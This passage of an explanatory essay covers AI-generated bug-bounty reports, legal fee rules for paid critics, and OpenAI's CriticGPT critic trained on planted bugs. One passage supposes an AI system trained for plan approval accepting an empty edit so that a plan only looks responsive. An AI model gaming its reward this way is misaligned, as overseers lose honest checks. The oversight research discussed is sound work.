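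In March, Google told researchers that its open-source bug bounty program would require stronger proof for some kinds of report, such as a demonstration in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a notice that TechRadar quotes in *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

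The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain (the systems it uses to build and distribute code) and may take some product flaws through its cloud program. Tom's Hardware, in *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, reports that Intel also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, although Intel has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason.

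Google has also revised its Android and Chrome programs to favour reports with concrete proof, a feasible demonstration of an attack and ideally a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Individual payments for some Chrome flaws may fall, but a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. Although Google is closing one program because of noise, SecurityWeek reports that it expected its total bounty payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025.

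### Did the rewards cause the noise?

Ending the rewards probably didn't cause the improvement in curl's reports. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Platforms that kept paying noticed a shift at about the same time. Ng reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that several of them named February as the turning point, and that HackenProof, which runs bounties for cryptocurrency software, linked it to more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6. In a poll that Stenberg called unscientific, maintainers of more than twenty other open-source projects, including Firefox and Django, told him that they were also receiving more and better reports. Maintainers who had noticed nothing unusual had less reason to answer.

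The rewards also don't fully explain why the reports got so bad in 2025. At Stenberg's request, HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but all of these programs offered money, so something else, possibly curl's fame, must have set it apart. At the conference where he spoke, an audience member from a project that had never paid a bounty said that its security reports had increased by 600%.

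Some evidence from later in 2026 suggests that rewards do attract junk. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote that fabricated reports to curl, which was not paying, had practically disappeared since the spring. In October, Google's open-source program, which was paying, found that most automated submissions were invalid, although people reporting to either could use the same AI tools. People hoping for quick money may be less likely to check a model's output, and they had no reason to send it to curl. But Google's program covers many projects, and its reviewers may judge validity differently. Platform-wide figures from HackerOne, which hosts paid bounties, point the other way. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year before, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable, a higher share than curl's, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne*.

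Within about three months, curl stopped paying for reports and changed its reporting site twice, and AI tools became much better. To separate the effect of rewards from that of the other changes, a project would have to offer rewards to some researchers and not to others during the same months. curl's record shows that a project can receive many valid reports without paying for them, at least when it is famous and finding flaws takes little effort. It is unknown whether curl would have received more with rewards.

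Many of those reports also had a sponsor. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, reported a high-severity flaw that the company's scanner had found. It was curl's first flaw of that severity since 2023, and the reproducer was so good that Stenberg urged people to read it and learn from it. AI companies whose tools search curl have their own reasons to pay for the work, such as showing what their models can do. Independent researchers without such backing are harder to replace. Under the old bounty, Harry Sintonen alone earned 25 of the 69 payments.

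Researchers can also gain from public credit. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in an international catalogue of known flaws, which a researcher can show to employers or clients. In February 2026, a researcher whose report curl had classed as an ordinary bug appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the catalogue. The flaw required a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE asked curl for an explanation three times before siding with the project in June. Ending cash rewards therefore does not end the disputes, because researchers still value CVEs. The CVE system also limits curl's ability to ignore small flaws. The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but others in the system could still have assigned CVEs to those flaws.

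### Proof that the reviewer can run

Stenberg asks researchers to include a reproducer, a self-contained script or program that triggers the flaw. The security team needs one to understand the problem and test the fix, so if the researcher doesn't supply it, the team has to write it. The reviewer has to be able to run the reproducer, since the false report of May 2025 included pages of convincing but fabricated output.

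The requirement used to deter weak reports because reproducers were hard to write, but Stenberg notes that this once complicated part of a researcher's work now takes "a prompt or two". The requirement still saves checking time. If running a script cuts the time to check a report from three hours to 15 minutes, the cost of checking in the earlier example falls from $6,000 to $500 per real flaw, even when only 5% of reports are valid.

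Reproducers do much less to filter out nitpicks. Anthropic's 45 reports to curl came with reproducers, and most of the bugs were real, but curl's maintainers still worked for days to decide which ones mattered. Many of the reports described sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. A script can prove that such a sequence fails, but not that anyone will run it. The hospital would face the same limit. A critic might demonstrate in a test copy of the system that a 200-character surname gets cut short, but the IT manager would still have to check whether any patient has one.

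Long reports can undo part of the saving. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, however simple or complex the problem is. His guide asks that a human write the first paragraph, explaining the flaw and its consequences in a few sentences. He argues that someone who cannot write that paragraph does not yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks for a proposed fix. Some of the patches curl received in the November batch were almost exactly right, but most still needed human work.

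### Limits on who may report, and how often

Since June 2026, Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once, after a rise in unchecked AI findings. Researchers who reach the undisclosed limit reportedly wait 30 days before they can file again, although they may ask for a higher limit (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). As with any cap on findings, a weak report uses up one of its sender's places.

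How much harm a limit on open reports does depends on how fast the company reviews them. A researcher with five places and five reports awaiting a decision cannot send a sixth, however serious it is, so slow review shuts out the most productive people first. Apple's option to request more capacity reduces that risk only if someone answers quickly. A limit would probably have done little harm at curl in the past, since Sintonen's 25 rewarded reports arrived over five and a half years, about one every two or three months. But it would have stopped a scanner from sending 45 reports in one email, five of which were real vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed those reports himself over several days, which spread out the work without discarding any of them.

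curl went further in July 2026 and accepted no vulnerability reports for the whole month. Its maintainers used the time for rest and for other repairs, and Stenberg judged afterwards that the break had gone well. No emergency had come to light, though he conceded that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. A pause of this kind protects the reviewers at the expense of delaying every finding, including the serious ones.

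Limits on each researcher work only if people can't evade them by opening new accounts, which is how banned curl reporters came back. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities before submitting reports, and in October it gave companies more control over how many reports their public programs receive. Stenberg's wish list for a reporting system includes limits on how often someone may report and a minimum account age.

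Reputation scores offer a gentler filter. HackerOne lowers a researcher's score when a company closes a report as "not applicable", but not when it closes one as "informative", meaning useful but not a vulnerability. Stenberg described the penalty as a mild deterrent. It also gave researchers a reason to argue over the label on a rejected report, which took up more of the team's time. It did not stop the false report of December 2023, whose sender had a decent score.

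A strict threshold would also exclude many people who find real flaws. By October 2024, curl's bounty had made 69 payments to 27 people, so 27 of those payments were someone's first. If curl had accepted reports only from researchers it had already rewarded, it would have turned away those 27 reports, and nobody could have qualified to submit the other 42. Reputation scores that carry over between companies reduce this problem, since a newcomer to curl may have a record elsewhere. A less drastic option is to use reputation only to decide which reports the team reads first. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more, once the flaw has been fixed for at least 30 days, so that researchers and their AI tools can learn what a good report looks like.

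### Fees and deposits

People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a fee for each report. When Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, he said he preferred to drop the rewards because collecting small payments from people in many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputed charges would add work for an already overloaded team. A fee would also prevent some people from reporting, including some who had found real flaws. He did not rule out adding a fee later.

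A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if it proved real, and thought the scheme might be a "cash cow". With 15% of reports confirmed, the project would keep an average of $7 per report. It would gain $10 by rejecting a report and lose $10 by accepting it, so researchers would have good reason to distrust its decisions. They would also need at least half their reports confirmed to break even, and few reporters to curl have managed that.

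Firedancer, software that Jump Crypto develops for the Solana cryptocurrency network, avoids this conflict by destroying the fee. Since October 2026, researchers who want a report considered for a bounty have had to give up one SOL, the network's token. Nobody receives it, so the team gains nothing by rejecting a report. Using cryptocurrency also avoids much of the trouble with international charges that worried Stenberg. The fee applies only to reports submitted for a reward, so someone who just wants a flaw fixed can presumably report it for free.

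The disadvantage is that honest researchers also lose the token, even when their finding duplicates one they couldn't have known about. The $20 deposit considered earlier cost a careful critic only $8 on average, but a $20 payment that is always destroyed costs the full $20. The difference is small next to a large bounty, but it matters when rewards are a few hundred dollars. Cantina also refunds honest mistakes, so careful researchers lose even less there.

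### Making the checking cheaper

Some programs have kept their rewards the same and tried to reduce the work of checking each report. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. In October it said AI was sorting 70% of submissions without human involvement, and it aimed for 85% by the end of the year. Immunefi, a rival platform whose submissions rose 136% in a year, introduced a tool that warns researchers of a likely duplicate before they file. HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and has hired more people to check reports.

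curl had a cheaper filter of this kind for proposed changes to its code, which AI tools also make easy to produce. More than 200 automated checks run on every change, and the maintainers need not spend time on one until it passes. Stenberg reported in January 2026 that low-quality changes had not been a problem for curl, even while it was struggling with vulnerability reports. The difference is that a change to the code either passes the tests or fails them, whereas a claim that something is a vulnerability usually needs a person to decide.

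Since 26 October 2026 curl has tried to share that work instead. It asks researchers to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can comment on whether a finding is real and how serious it is. Attackers can read public reports too, so the project keeps reports of high and critical flaws private. Stenberg expects the work to be spread over more people, but he doesn't expect each report to take less of it.

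When a person wrongly rejects a report, the researcher may complain, but sorting software that closes thousands of reports could discard a serious flaw without anyone noticing, particularly if the sender is a newcomer who gives up. A platform can measure this risk by having people recheck a random sample of the reports the software closed. If one in 200 of those describes a real flaw, and the software closes 4,000 reports a month, it discards about 20 real flaws a month.

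## Legal fees: paying lawyers and objectors for challenges that matter

Legislatures and courts have been deciding when to pay people for finding fault for much longer than software companies have. Lawyers respond to fee rules much as bug hunters respond to bounties, and new statutes and rulings take effect on known dates, so economists can sometimes compare cases before and after a change. Four American rules each base payment on something different: a violation, a change in the challenged plan, a contribution to the decision, or a win in court.

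### A fine for every false patent mark

American law forbids companies from labeling a product as patented when it isn't, because the label may scare off competitors. Until 2011, anyone could sue over a false label and split the fine with the federal government. The maximum fine was $500 "for every such offense", according to Gordon on Patent Cases (2009), so the value of a suit depended on what counted as one offense. Some trial courts had treated a whole production run as a single offense, which left little financial reason to sue, according to Mondaq (2010).

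Forest Group had marked a shipment of stilts for builders and painters with a patent that did not cover them, and a trial court fined it $500 for that one decision. Filewrapper's *False marking applies on a per article basis* (2010) reports that in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool*, in December 2009, the appeals court ordered the trial court to base the fine on the number of stilts. This greatly increased the possible fines for mass-produced goods, such as a million plastic lids stamped with a false patent number.

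| How the court sets the fine | Total fine | Half for the person who sued |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, at $500 | $500 | $250 |
| A million lids, at a tenth of a cent each | $1,000 | $500 |
| A million lids, at half a cent each | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| A million lids, at $500 each | $500 million | $250 million |

The appeals court foresaw that "marking trolls" might sue purely for money, and said a judge could fine a maker of cheap goods a fraction of a penny per article. But a company could not know which row of the table a judge would choose, so it might pay several thousand dollars to settle a suit worth far less. False marks were also easy to find. Anyone could read the patent number on a lid and check whether the patent had expired, but an expired number rarely hurt anybody.

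A wave of suits followed, and Congress stopped it with the America Invents Act of 2011. Only the government can now sue for the fine on each mark. A competitor can still sue for compensation, but it has to show that the false mark injured its business. The act also allows products to carry the number of an expired patent that once covered them.

### Merger suits that won extra paperwork

Stockholders vote on whether to accept a merger, and their lawyers can sue to block it if the directors agreed to a poor price or told stockholders too little. Lawyers were suing over virtually every takeover of a public company by the time of *In re Trulia, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Bouchard, 2016). In that opinion, Andre Bouchard, then the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over many large American companies, described how most of these suits ended.

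A company facing such a suit risks a court order that delays the deal. To avoid this, it offers to add information to the document stockholders read before voting. In return, the stockholders give up their right to sue over the merger, and the lawyers who brought the case collect a fee. Delaware judges had often approved these settlements even when the added information had little value, so the company could provide it at almost no cost.

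In July 2014 Zillow, a property website, agreed to buy its rival Trulia for about $3.5 billion in stock. Four Trulia stockholders filed nearly identical suits alleging an unfair price. Their lawyers questioned one director and one banker, then filed a brief whose arguments dealt only with missing information. The stockholders settled in November, less than four months after the companies announced the deal. Trulia published more detail, including some figures on the savings that its financial adviser expected from the merger, which were Bouchard's main example of unimportant information. Of the shares voted, 99.15% supported the deal. The stockholders received no money, and their lawyers asked for up to $375,000, which the companies agreed not to oppose.

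Once the two sides had settled, both wanted Bouchard to approve the deal, and no stockholder objected, so he heard no opposing argument. Sean Griffith, a law professor who had studied such settlements, then asked to submit a brief. Bouchard found that none of the new information disclosed under the settlement was material or even helpful, and he refused to approve the deal.

He also worried about the claims stockholders would give up in the settlement. Merger suits sometimes uncover serious wrongdoing, and he cited a case in which a court held directors liable for $148 million. A lawyer who can earn a six-figure fee within months by asking for more paperwork has little reason to look for such a claim, and the settlement would have stopped every other stockholder from bringing one.

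After *Trulia*, the added information has to correct a plainly material omission or misstatement, and stockholders can give up only claims about disclosure (Walsh and Sims, *Trulia and the Demise of “Disclosure Only” Settlements in Delaware*). "Plainly" means that materiality should not be a close call. A settlement passed this test within weeks of *Trulia* because the company had disclosed its managers' financial projections (Fox Rothschild, *Post-Trulia Disclosure Settlement Approved*, 2016). Excluding close calls suits a payer whose experts often disagree about importance, as the scientists in the peer review study did. The payer will sometimes refuse to pay for a flaw that mattered, but will have fewer arguments about borderline ones.

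Many merger lawyers responded by suing in federal courts. The federal appeals court in Chicago adopted Delaware's test later in 2016, which made it harder to settle on behalf of all stockholders there too. But a judge has to approve a settlement only if it binds the other stockholders. A lawyer who sues for one client can drop the case once the company adds a few paragraphs to its disclosures, and the company can pay a "mootness fee" without a judge reviewing whether the new paragraphs were useful, though the other stockholders keep their claims. In Delaware, where the court may have to set the fee, the court said in *Anderson v. Magellan Health* (2023) that lawyers should earn one only for material information.

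In these cases, the company pays its own critics to stop objecting, which gives both sides a reason to agree on a change that makes no difference. The model in *Advocates* avoids this problem because the decision maker controls the payment and the two paid advocates want opposite outcomes.

### California's payments to critics of utility plans

California pays people to criticise utility companies' plans. An electricity, gas, water or telephone company that wants to raise its rates usually needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which hears evidence in a proceeding much like a trial. The company can afford lawyers and engineers, and the commission's *Intervenor Compensation Program* exists so that groups representing households and small businesses can afford them too. These groups are called intervenors, and their claims for payment go through the following steps.

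1. The judge holds a conference to plan the proceeding. An intervenor that will want payment then has 30 days to file a notice of intent, according to Public.law's *Public Utilities Code section 1804*. The notice covers the issues it plans to argue, its budget and its costs.
2. The utility and other parties have 15 days to respond to the notice. If the commission finds the group eligible, the group stays eligible in later phases of the same proceeding, under the rules of the California Public Utilities Commission.
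3. The group questions witnesses, files evidence and proposes changes, all at its own expense. The commission then decides on the utility's request.
4. The group can file a claim once the commission has decided an issue on which the group thinks it made a difference. The last date is 60 days after the decision that closes the proceeding.
5. The commission decides whether the group made a "substantial contribution" and how much of its work to pay for. The utility pays the award and recovers the money through its customers' bills.

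Under state law, a group's contribution is substantial if it substantially helped the commission reach its decision because the decision adopted, at least in part, a factual claim, legal argument or recommendation the group made. The group can be paid without defeating the plan, even for a factual claim that supports it, if the commission relies on that claim. A critic under this rule would therefore have a reason to mention the backup in step 9 of the hospital plan.

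The California Public Utilities Commission once considered a more generous standard that would have paid groups for taking part in good faith, which would have been close to a flat fee. It refused because, it said, the test would have lost so much of its "accountability and control value" that it became meaningless.

Claimants do not always complete these steps separately. After two consumer groups, The Utility Reform Network (TURN) and the Utility Consumers' Action Network, joined one case, no planning conference took place, and for a while they could not tell whether the California Public Utilities Commission would dismiss it. They therefore filed their notice and their claim together, within 60 days, according to the commission's decision on the claim.

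The main legal challenge to the program also came from dismissed cases. TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology, which works on behalf of disabled people, took part in a complicated review of a merger involving AT&T. The commission dismissed the review as moot, for reasons unrelated to the proceeding, but still paid both groups. AT&T's companies asked the courts to cancel the awards, arguing that the groups could not have helped the commission make its decision, according to the California Court of Appeal's *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*.

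In 2016 the court accepted that a group can earn payment in a case that ends without a ruling on the merits, if it helped with some order that formed part of the outcome. The commission awarded the money again, and in 2018 the court cancelled the new award. The commission has to connect the amount to the group's contribution. According to Justia's summary of *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018), helping with one interim or procedural order did not by itself justify "awarding every penny" that a group claimed for the whole proceeding.

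An intervenor gets nothing for the issues on which it fails, and on the others it gets paid for its hours, however much its argument saved customers. Suppose a group spends $10,000 of staff time on an issue and has a 40% chance of making a substantial contribution. If the award only repays the $10,000, the group gets back $4,000 on average. To break even, it needs an award of 2.5 times what the work cost. The commission pays market rates, so a charity whose lawyers accept low salaries may come close to breaking even, but a firm that pays market salaries would lose money. The program therefore suits groups that have income from donors or members as well as fees.

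Paying by the hour also rewards slow work more than fast work. The notice of intent limits this a little because the commission can compare the claim with the budget. A harder problem is that the commission judges contributions to its own decisions, so it may be generous to a group whose arguments it liked, or reluctant to admit that an outsider changed its mind. The utility pays, so generosity costs the commission nothing, which may be why a phone company rather than the commission brought the case about every penny.

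### Making the losing side pay

In most countries the losing side in a lawsuit pays the winner's legal fees, but in the United States each side normally pays its own. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) sets out what should change when a court switches from one rule to the other. Suppose each side expects to spend $20,000 on a case that goes to trial.

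| Claim | Award if it wins | Chance of winning | Average gain if each side pays its own fees | Average gain if the loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $100,000 | 25% | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Even | $100,000 | 50% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Strong | $100,000 | 80% | $60,000 | $72,000 |
| Strong but small | $15,000 | 90% | −$6,500 | $9,500 |

The loser-pays rule makes the weak claim unprofitable and the strong ones more valuable. It also makes the small claim worth bringing. The rule helps any plaintiff whose chance of winning is greater than the defendant's share of the combined legal costs. In this example, that share is 50%. Requiring a deposit with each bug bounty report similarly discourages weak reports, but most bounties don't also repay a successful researcher's costs.

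Florida tried the loser-pays rule for medical malpractice, covering injuries from July 1980 until its repeal in 1985. Doctors and insurers had lobbied for it, hoping to discourage weak suits. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes later used insurers' records to compare 5,369 claims under the rule with 2,685 under the normal one, all from October 1985 to June 1988, and added national records from the 1970s. *Greater Justice, Lower Cost* (Gryphon 2008), a report that argues for loser-pays rules, gives the results of their 1990 study.

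| | Each side pays its own fees | Loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 44% | 54% |
| Claims settled | 46% | 40% |
| Claims that went to trial | 11% | 6% |
| Average settlement | $73,786 | $94,489 |
| Settlements under $10,000 | 49% | Under 37% |
| Average award at trial | $25,190 | $69,390 |

Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs also won more often at trial. They concluded that the claims that survived to settlement or trial must have been better on average.

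Larger settlements alone would not prove this. If both sides agree that the strong claim in the table has an 80% chance of winning and split the difference between their positions, it settles for $80,000 under the normal rule. The same claim settles for $92,000 if the loser pays, because the defendant would probably end up paying both lawyers. Higher win rates would be stronger evidence that claims had improved.

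Averages can also mislead because researchers see trial awards only for claims that reach trial. If the rule moves some claims from settlement to trial, both averages change even though no claim has improved. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a statistical model that relies on strong assumptions. Helland and Yoon instead calculated the highest and lowest effects consistent with any pattern of cases moving from settlement to trial. They used Florida claims that closed between 1976 and 1989, excluding those with injury or filing dates close to a change in the rule.

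Helland and Yoon found that the median trial award and the average settlement still rose under loser pays, though the evidence that the rule raised legal costs was weaker than in the earlier work. They found no sign that more plaintiffs dropped their claims. Insurers recorded 32.9% of claims as dropped under loser pays and 35.6% without it, the reverse of the earlier pattern. When Helland and Yoon allowed for the possibility that the rule affected dropping, the improvement in trial cases held, but the settlement result did not hold under the most extreme assumptions.

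Plaintiffs seem to have timed their suits to get the rule that suited them. Helland and Yoon noticed that new suits over 1984 injuries jumped in August and September 1985, just before the repeal, which suggests that people with good claims hurried to file under loser pays. A smaller rush came before the rule began in 1980, presumably from people who wanted to avoid it.

Florida's rule ended after five years because its supporters turned against it. Doctors who won often could not collect their legal fees from patients with no money, and a court ordered one doctor who lost to pay the other side's lawyers a multimillion-dollar fee. Gryphon thinks the state gave up on the rule too early.

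### Sound claims that people can't afford to lose

The main objection to loser pays is that it also deters people with good claims. The strong claim in the earlier table is worth $72,000 on average, but it carries a 20% chance of owing $40,000 in legal fees. A hospital or an insurer can accept that risk because it fights many cases, but a family with $50,000 in savings may decide not to sue. A plaintiff with no savings faces little risk because nobody can collect from them, so the rule is hardest on people with modest savings.

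Alaska, which has had a loser-pays rule since 1884, offers some support for this. Lawyers there told the state's judicial council that frivolous suits mostly came from people acting on emotion, many of whom could not have paid the winner's fees anyway. The council nevertheless concluded that the rule reduced weak suits from middle-income people. It almost certainly also made them more hesitant to bring sound but uncertain claims, even though Alaska requires a losing plaintiff to pay only 20 to 30% of the winner's fees.

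The fall in Florida settlements under $10,000 may mean that nuisance claims disappeared, as Gryphon suggests, but a loss of small, sound claims would cause the same fall. The Florida figures cannot show which happened, because insurers' files have no record of people who never complained.

Gryphon's main reply is insurance. In England, a plaintiff's lawyer can buy a policy at the start of a suit that pays the other side's fees if the case fails. These policies cost about £100 to £200 at the time of her report. By one trade estimate, plaintiffs bought them in three out of four suits with a form of no-win, no-fee agreement. Insurers also help screen out weak suits, because they reject claims that look hopeless or charge more to cover them. A plaintiff with a sound but unusual claim might still struggle to get a policy.

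She also proposes capping what the loser pays at 30% of the gap between the final judgment and the loser's last early settlement offer, so anyone who had made a reasonable offer would owe little. Gryphon (2017) adds that the normal American rule already treats people with good claims badly, since a no-win, no-fee lawyer usually keeps a third of what the client recovers. That comparison is fair for people who win, but it does less to ease the fear of losing, because under the American rule a client whose case fails does not have to pay the other side's lawyers.

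### Paying a critic under each rule

A hospital that pays its critic per violation has to decide what counts as one violation. Suppose the rule for merging patients with the same name and date of birth appears in 3 steps of the plan and would wrongly join 2,000 pairs of records. At $50 per violation, the critic would earn $50 if the rule counts as one violation, $150 if each step counts, and $100,000 if each pair counts. The hospital could say in advance that all problems resolved by the same fix count as one violation. It could also follow the America Invents Act and pay according to harm, but then someone would have to estimate the harm of each finding, which takes longer than counting.

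If the hospital pays for any change to the plan, it needs to control who can agree to one. An AI system rewarded in training for getting plans approved may readily accept an edit such as "staff will monitor the migration carefully". The critic would then collect a fee and the plan would look responsive, but the allergy notes still wouldn't carry over. The IT manager, who gains nothing from a quick agreement, should decide whether the edit is plainly material. Bouchard had to rely on a professor who volunteered to argue the other side, so it would help to ask another person or model to argue that the edit isn't plainly material. All other objections should stay open after the hospital pays for an edit.

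Under California's rule, the IT manager would have to keep a record of reasons. Before starting, the critic would list the topics it plans to examine and the expected hours for each. The manager would then note which findings shaped the final decision. Suppose the critic spends four hours on the allergy notes, which changes the plan, and six on network security, where it finds no problem. At $100 an hour, the hospital could pay $400 for the allergy work alone. But if the manager approved the network steps because of the critic's check, the other $600 of work was useful too, so the record should include checks that found no problem but that the manager relied on. The hospital would also have to decide in advance what it owes if it abandons the migration for an unrelated reason while the critic is still working.

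Under loser pays, a critic whose finding is wrong would cover the cost of checking it, and the hospital would cover the critic's costs when the finding is right. The repayment matters as well as the charge. Suppose a finding costs $100 to write, earns an $80 reward if it is right, and has a 90% chance of being right. With the reward alone, the critic would lose $28 on average and so wouldn't report it. If the hospital also repays the $100 for a correct finding and charges $50 for a wrong one, the critic gains $57 on average. The hospital should collect the $50 in advance, since Florida's doctors found it hard to collect afterwards.

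The charge should apply only to paid outside critics. Otherwise, a nurse who is 70% sure that the plan leaves out the emergency department's database would lose $15 on average by speaking up, with no reward to offset the loss. A model in training has no savings to lose, so a laboratory can subtract the full cost of a false alarm from the model's reward without excluding it as a critic, as long as someone can tell which alarms were false.

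## Training critique models on human ratings

A lab can reduce a model's reward for false alarms only if someone identifies them. OpenAI paid programmers to do this for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code. McAleese and colleagues described it in June 2024. Both models have since been superseded, but CriticGPT was the first full design for training a critic on human ratings, and it shaped OpenAI's later code reviewer.

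ChatGPT already learned from human ratings. People compared several of its answers to the same question, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answers they would prefer. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This method rewards a faulty program whenever the raters overlook the fault, so OpenAI wanted a critic that would point out faults to the raters.

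### From planted bugs to a reward

To make most of the training data, a contractor inserted a bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. In one case, ChatGPT's code made a list of separate empty lists. The contractor changed it so that every entry was the same list, and editing one entry would then edit them all.

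OpenAI gave the contractors a critic model and asked them to plant bugs that the model missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. It also replaced the model twice during the project, so the contractors tested later bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the damaged program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

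- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain an invented problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the others?

The reward model learned to predict only the last answer, so a false alarm lowered a critique's reward only as far as it lowered the contractor's overall opinion. OpenAI told contractors to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but it didn't set a penalty for each false claim. In the terms of the submission inequality, each contractor intuitively chose the reward for a real flaw and the penalty for a false one, and the reward model learned something like the average.

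OpenAI then trained CriticGPT with the reward model's score as its reward.

### Why the ratings agreed better with planted bugs

A contractor who has just planted a bug in a program can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Without a known bug, a rater may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique missed, and may prefer the better-written critique. Many ordinary programs also have no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little.

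McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more about whether a critique caught a planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer, and agreed significantly more when the program had a planted bug and came with a description of it. When raters contradict each other, a reward model can learn only the preferences they share, which may include a preference for a confident style.

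The team also trained critics without any planted bugs, and these did far worse on both planted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers suspected that the less consistent ratings had produced a worse reward model. They used GPT-4 in place of human raters for this comparison and didn't repeat it with people.

A critic trained on planted flaws learns to look for the kinds of flaws people plant. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Those bugs were also more severe, on average, and harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's natural ones. If a laboratory planted flaws in hospital plans mainly by deleting steps, its critic might catch a missing rollback step but overlook a flawed rule for merging patient records. A critic trained mostly on faulty programs may also fail to learn when to report nothing.

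Planted bugs could also leave traces that give them away. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell programs with planted bugs from untouched ones. Small models struggled, so the bugs left no obvious traces, although larger models did better.

### Choosing how many problems to report

With training alone, CriticGPT's critiques were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but on naturally occurring bugs they could be less comprehensive. OpenAI therefore added a search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, to produce longer critiques without retraining the model.

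The search forces the model to start by quoting a passage of the program, after which it has to say what is wrong with that passage. It generates four such beginnings and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the model add another quotation and comment to each, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That produces 28 critiques, 4 in the first round and 8 in each of the other three. The search picks the critique with the highest value of

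reward score + bonus × number of passages quoted

The following invented scores show what the bonus does.

| Critique | Reward score | Total with a bonus of 0.1 | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two comments | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Four comments | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| Six comments | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

The search picks a longer critique when each added comment lowers the reward score by less than the bonus. Raising the bonus therefore favours recall over precision. OpenAI tried four bonus sizes, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the one that gave four as its standard.

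The bonus rewards every flaw claimed, as did the scheme that overwhelmed the hospital's reviewer with noise. The bonus works better here because the reward score falls when a comment looks weak. If the reward model can't recognise a false claim, the score doesn't fall and the search adds the claim.

The same search improved ordinary ChatGPT, but ChatGPT never matched the trained critic's precision, even when the critic's reward model chose among ChatGPT's critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus was best for their final purpose of training better models. Finding out would have required separate ratings and a separately trained model for each setting, which was too expensive.

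### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the paid reviewers, who took a median of about fifty minutes per program. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. They caught fewer bugs mostly because they made fewer comments, but some also didn't know the code libraries involved. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more bugs than the reviewers, so CriticGPT's special training explains only part of its lead. The researchers thought some people could surely outperform the models.

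Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of the paid reviewers more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The abstract of the CriticGPT paper gives the 63% for a comparison with people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives it for a comparison with ChatGPT. Both are correct, because the paper's detailed results show that, on natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT to people 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT 62.7% of the time.

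In one critique, CriticGPT caught a real flaw but also raised a needless complaint. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which nobody had asked to change.

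OpenAI tested whether people could filter out such complaints by giving contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft to edit. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. People working alone made the fewest false claims but missed much more.

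OpenAI also ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers.

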